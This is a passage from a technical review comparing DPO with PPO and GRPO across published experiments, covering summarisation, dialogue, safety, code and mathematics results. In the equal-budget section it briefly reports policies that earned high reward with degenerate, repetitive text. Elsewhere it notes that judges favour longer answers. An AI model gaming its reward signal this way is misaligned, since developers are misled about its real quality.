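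When no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, training finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by altering artificial preferences so that no scores fitted them exactly but the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores learned from the altered and original preferences came about equally close to their target. But the average error in predicted vote shares was 6.6 percentage points with the altered preferences and 2.8 with the originals.

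A reward model's accuracy also depends on the data used to train it. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. The one trained on UltraFeedback was 82.2% accurate, while two trained on datasets that emphasise safety were 74.0% and 74.8% accurate.

The ranking also has some theoretical support. Dong and colleagues cite one proof that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single person labels each pair, and another that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make it do so. The Borda count and the majority therefore need not conflict, though they still can under ordinary training on pooled votes.

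This defence works best for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, while PPO and DPO also depend on the gaps between them. In the example with three votes of 70%, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.15, but the votes on that pair alone give a gap of 0.85. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to C's under the optimal policy is about 21 times higher with the fitted gap than with the gap of 0.85.

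## Experiments that compare the methods directly

The theory favours DPO under some conditions and two-stage RLHF under others, but a developer can't tell from the theory which conditions hold for a real model and dataset. Since 2023, several groups have trained the same starting model with both methods and compared the answers. DPO did better in the earliest comparison, but methods that learn from answers the model generates during training did better in most of the later ones.

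### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023. In the first, they trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each policy gained and how far it moved from the reference policy, expressed as KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

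The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. When both policies always output the most likely token, GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. With more random sampling, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the untrained model, while DPO's fell much less. People who compared the two policies' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time.

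A small change in GPT-4's prompt reversed the result of that direct comparison. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary summarised the post better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

The third task, dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, provides little evidence about PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than the base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

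A weak reward model, a common objection to these results, could explain PPO's performance on the summaries but not on sentiment, where one version of PPO had the true reward. On the summaries, best-of-N sampling, which also relies on a learned reward model, had a lower peak than DPO. Stiennon and colleagues had also reported a 61% win rate over human-written summaries for a PPO model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used human judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a well-trained PPO policy more than four times the size to do better than 57%. DPO's results might have improved with more tuning too, since Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned its β.

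### PPO with better settings

In 2024, Xu and colleagues investigated whether PPO's weak results in academic work came from poor settings. They found changes that stabilised PPO, then compared it with offline and iterative DPO.

The dialogue experiment used Llama 2 7B, trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. A reward model not used in training scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42 comparisons and DPO's in 30, with 28 ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36, lost 28 and tied 36. If there were only 100 comparisons, as these figures suggest, two equally good models would produce a gap at least as large as 42 to 30 about one time in five, so GPT-4's preferences are weaker evidence for PPO than the reward scores.

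The safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The more helpful answer in a pair counted as chosen if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one did. The helpfulness scores below are relative to those of Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
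| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also dropping pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also dropping pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the first model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the extra fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.47 |

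The first DPO run did badly largely because its starting model had learned from a different kind of answer than the dataset contained. Extra fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset reduced this mismatch and raised the share of safe answers by 16 percentage points. Dropping pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised the share further, which fits the finding of Razin and colleagues that DPO can go wrong on pairs of similar answers. But helpfulness fell sharply, because this also removed the pairs of two safe answers, the only ones in which the chosen answer was picked for its helpfulness. Iterative DPO became as safe as PPO but remained much less helpful.

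PPO's largest lead was in programming, with CodeLlama-34B. The APPS figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem, and ten were submitted after checks on public tests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
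| Offline DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the problems. PPO beat AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, which had solved 16.4%. However, PPO received the test results directly as its reward. The programming results therefore show what reinforcement learning can do with an almost perfect reward, but don't test the full two-stage method, in which a reward model learns from preference pairs.

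### A small average gap between PPO and DPO

Ivison and colleagues, also in 2024, compared direct preference optimisation with reward-model training followed by PPO on five preference datasets, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks. It was 2.9 points ahead in coding but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness.

Better preference data made more difference than the choice of method. The accuracy of the labels mattered most, more than the quality of the answers being compared. Larger reward models helped mainly in mathematics. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by Lambert, who worked on the study, describes the same experience. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points. After that, the team couldn't reliably gain more from a 70-billion-parameter reward model or extra reasoning prompts.

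These results apply more readily to ordinary preference training than the programming results of Xu and colleagues, because PPO had to use a learned reward model in these experiments. They suggest that PPO brings a modest benefit but takes a good deal of extra work.

### One reward model, three methods

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) mainly tested whether models handle everyday requests better when they write out some reasoning first. To check that the answer didn't depend on the training method, they trained every model separately with DPO, PPO and GRPO. All three methods used the same public reward model and about 7,500 prompts from real users. They had first trained each starting model on about 6,000 answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

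The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing, instruction following and general knowledge. In each cell, the first figure is for models that answer directly and the second for models that reason first.

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 / 31.2 | 34.5 / 36.3 | 36.5 / 39.0 | 40.5 / 42.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.2 / 37.8 | 40.0 / 43.0 | 45.5 / 48.5 | 45.1 / 48.9 |
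| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.0 / 33.0 | 33.7 / 37.4 | 36.8 / 39.3 | 38.7 / 40.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 32.0 / 34.1 | 34.5 / 37.9 | 38.5 / 42.2 | 40.0 / 43.9 |

DPO improved every model but scored lowest of the three methods in all eight comparisons. On average, it scored 3.6 points below PPO and 5.3 below GRPO. The DPO training was offline, because the starting model generated all the answers before training began. The paper calls it "on-policy" because the answers came from the model itself.

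The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, since DPO and GRPO each used about 60,000 scored answers and took roughly 120 training steps. But GRPO used fresh answers and a much weaker KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with a β of 0.1 for DPO. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences from the effect of the loss.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. For Llama 3.1 8B answering directly, the average score on the three chat benchmarks was 19.3 with DPO and 32.1 with GRPO. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the reward model with ArmoRM, another popular one of about the same size, GRPO's score fell to 8.8.

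In these experiments, GRPO gained the most from the reward model, but it scored lower than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as avoiding commas. Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly, scored 50.5 before preference training, 51.4 after DPO, 42.0 after PPO and 36.8 after GRPO. The paper's explanation is that the reward model is bad at detecting whether an answer follows such instructions.

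PPO was less dependable than GRPO when training started from a raw pretrained model, without the Gemini answers. Among the models that answered directly, DPO raised Qwen's chat average from −19.8 to 0.9 and GRPO to 23.5, but PPO lowered it to −22.0. With Llama, PPO worked well and DPO hardly helped, so a developer who tried only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either method.

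### Equal tuning budgets

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave 17 methods the same tuning budget. For each method they chose three settings and tried three values of each, in more than 3,500 training runs overall. All the runs used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the version of DPO they tested was online. A 7-billion-parameter judge model compared the best version from each method with the model before preference training, on 200 prompts per task.

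| Method | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |

Online DPO matched the simpler policy-gradient methods and beat PPO by 10 or 11 points. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that simpler policy-gradient methods did better than PPO. But an equal budget doesn't guarantee equally good settings. For PPO, the search covered the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the randomness of sampling, but not batch size, which had made a large difference to PPO in the programming experiments of Xu and colleagues.

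The judge was also only about 70% accurate. If its mistakes had been random, no method's expected win rate could have exceeded 70%, however good its answers. GRPO won 75% of comparisons on summaries, so either chance raised its score or the judge's mistakes favoured it. Some policies also earned high rewards with degenerate text, including one that kept repeating one word fragment.

### Results that change with model size and task

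*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and a single codebase. The model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 34.0% of the problems after offline DPO and 32.5% after a version of GRPO, which used about 46 times as much compute. The model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 49.1% after DPO and 58.0% after GRPO. Li suggests that the larger model finds enough correct solutions by itself to learn from them.

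The nine-point advantage didn't carry over to other tests. On MATH, which has harder problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.6% after GRPO and 26.5% after DPO. On three tests of general reasoning, the two versions also differed by less than a point. Training on GSM8K probably taught the models, in part, how to format an answer. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the marking software searched the text for the right number, but 10.7% when it accepted only answers in the expected format.

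Li did no reinforcement learning at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether GRPO would have kept its lead in larger models. The ranking of the offline methods changed with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the answer's length, was the worst of them at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. All the methods shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

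Li also tried 19 alternatives to the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. The best alternative was 4.1 points ahead, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of methods tested. The result is a good reason to distrust claims of small improvements over DPO, though it doesn't prove that all the losses are equally good.

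*Aletheia* (2026) describes training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge computer code. Fine-tuning on fresh correct answers beat fine-tuning on a fixed set by 13.6 points for small models and 8.6 points for large ones. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that the advantage of online training shrank as the policy grew, although judging code is a narrow task. The paper recommends offline DPO for medium and large models because it gives good results with much less compute.

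The result of a comparison can depend on when training stops, which helps to explain why DPO did so well in 2023. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) compares offline DPO with GRPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. While both policies were still close to the reference, DPO had the higher win rate at a similar KL divergence, as it had in the sentiment task of Rafailov and colleagues. With further training, DPO's win rate peaked and fell, even though the model kept getting better at predicting labels on held-out pairs. GRPO's win rate rose throughout the range measured.

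### Why DPO failed on code but worked in mathematics

Iterative DPO made CodeLlama worse at programming, but online DPO matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The difference can't be due to bad labels, because a program checked the answers in both studies.

A more likely reason is where the correct answers came from. For APPS, Xu and colleagues had the model write five programs per problem and ran the tests to see which were correct. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. On the test problems, the fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model solved about 10% of the interview problems and 4% of the competition problems within five attempts. If the training problems were equally hard for it, at least nine out of ten pairs at those levels consisted of a solution from the dataset and one of the model's own failed programs.

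Such a pair differs in style as well as correctness, so DPO can reduce its loss by making the model's usual way of writing code less likely, without making any correct program more likely. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. The CodeContests run fits this account, since all its pairs came from the dataset and the model ended up writing fragments that nobody had chosen.

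In the mathematics experiments, the model wrote both answers in every pair. It could already solve nearly half of Math500, so it often produced both correct and incorrect solutions. The online and semi-online runs also refreshed the pairs more often than iterative DPO. PPO had a similar advantage on code, because it learned only from the model's own programs and their test results.

This explanation accounts for the known facts, but neither study tested it, and the studies also differed in their models and answer lengths. One could test it by running online DPO on code, using only problems for which the model has written both a correct and an incorrect program.

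A narrower experiment supports one part of the explanation. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO and GRPO on a task where a model adjusts sound in response to a conversation and must use a fixed output format. The paper reports that DPO often broke the format when β was low. GRPO always followed it, even without a KL penalty, because every badly formatted answer it sampled received a reward of −1. An offline dataset includes no such penalty for mistakes that appear only during training.

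The source of the answers also explains much of the disagreement between other studies. According to *Humanline* (2025), earlier experiments found that online DPO closes much but not all of the gap with PPO. When researchers ran PPO on a fixed dataset, it did about as well as offline DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality, but also warns that relying too heavily on the model's own answers can make DPO unstable.

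Fresh answers can't fully explain the advantages of a separate reward model, since Swamy et al. and Shi et al. found advantages even when the methods used the same comparisons.

### Tuning, judges and old models

Researchers who compare the methods tend to know one better than the other. Rafailov and colleagues, who invented DPO, found that it beat PPO, while Xu and colleagues, who wanted to improve PPO, found the opposite. Xu and colleagues also showed how much the settings matter. On introductory APPS problems, the difference between PPO's baseline and best settings was larger than any gap between PPO and iterative DPO in their programming results.

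DPO needs careful tuning too. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes from the same family. The best learning rate changed with model size, and the best settings for one dataset didn't transfer to another. Short trial runs were enough to find good settings, with much less compute than full runs. By this standard, most of the comparisons are unfair to at least one method. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, say they didn't extensively optimise their settings, and they list a single learning rate and β for all their DPO runs.

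AI judges are another source of error because they, like reward models, often prefer longer answers. In the experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues, GRPO made Llama 3.1 8B's answers about 170 words longer on average. The chat benchmarks they used partly correct for length or style, but such corrections can miss other habits that judges like. Interconnects describes PPO models that scored well on length-corrected AlpacaEval as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". Ivison and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including tests with right and wrong answers, and found a much smaller gap between the methods.

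Human judgements would help, but they are rare. Bhaskar and colleagues had people rank answers to 50 prompts, but only to compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Among the larger comparisons, the summarisation experiment by Rafailov and colleagues is still the main case in which people judged DPO's output directly against PPO's.

The models are also small by current standards. The early results come from GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2, and the largest model in any of these comparisons has 34 billion parameters. The newer studies use better models, but only up to 14 billion parameters. Since rankings have changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they may change again for models many times larger.

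### What developers use

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 include both methods, often at different stages. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers usually use reinforcement learning with the result of the check as the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues call this the standard method for such tasks. This method needs no preference pairs or reward model, so it isn't a direct alternative to DPO.

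The choice between DPO and a reward model arises mainly for open-ended requests. Olmo 3, LLM-jp-4 and the other recent models mentioned above were trained partly with DPO. These models are all open, so their recipes are weak evidence of what the developers of the strongest closed models do.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, takes the two-stage route instead. Its last stage is reinforcement learning against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, to make answers concise, helpful and harmless where no program can check them. The developers used only the prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset; the policy wrote new answers, and the reward model scored them. Using a public reward model avoids the cost of collecting preference pairs and training a new one, which makes this route much cheaper than it was for InstructGPT.

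The developers still had to work around the reward model's weaknesses. They reduced the scores of overlong answers, but only when those scores were positive. They also tried prompts from HelpSteer3, which cover a wider range of tasks, but the reward model had trouble scoring the answers reliably. The reward therefore rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The developers released a checkpoint from the 29th iteration of the run with the narrower prompts.
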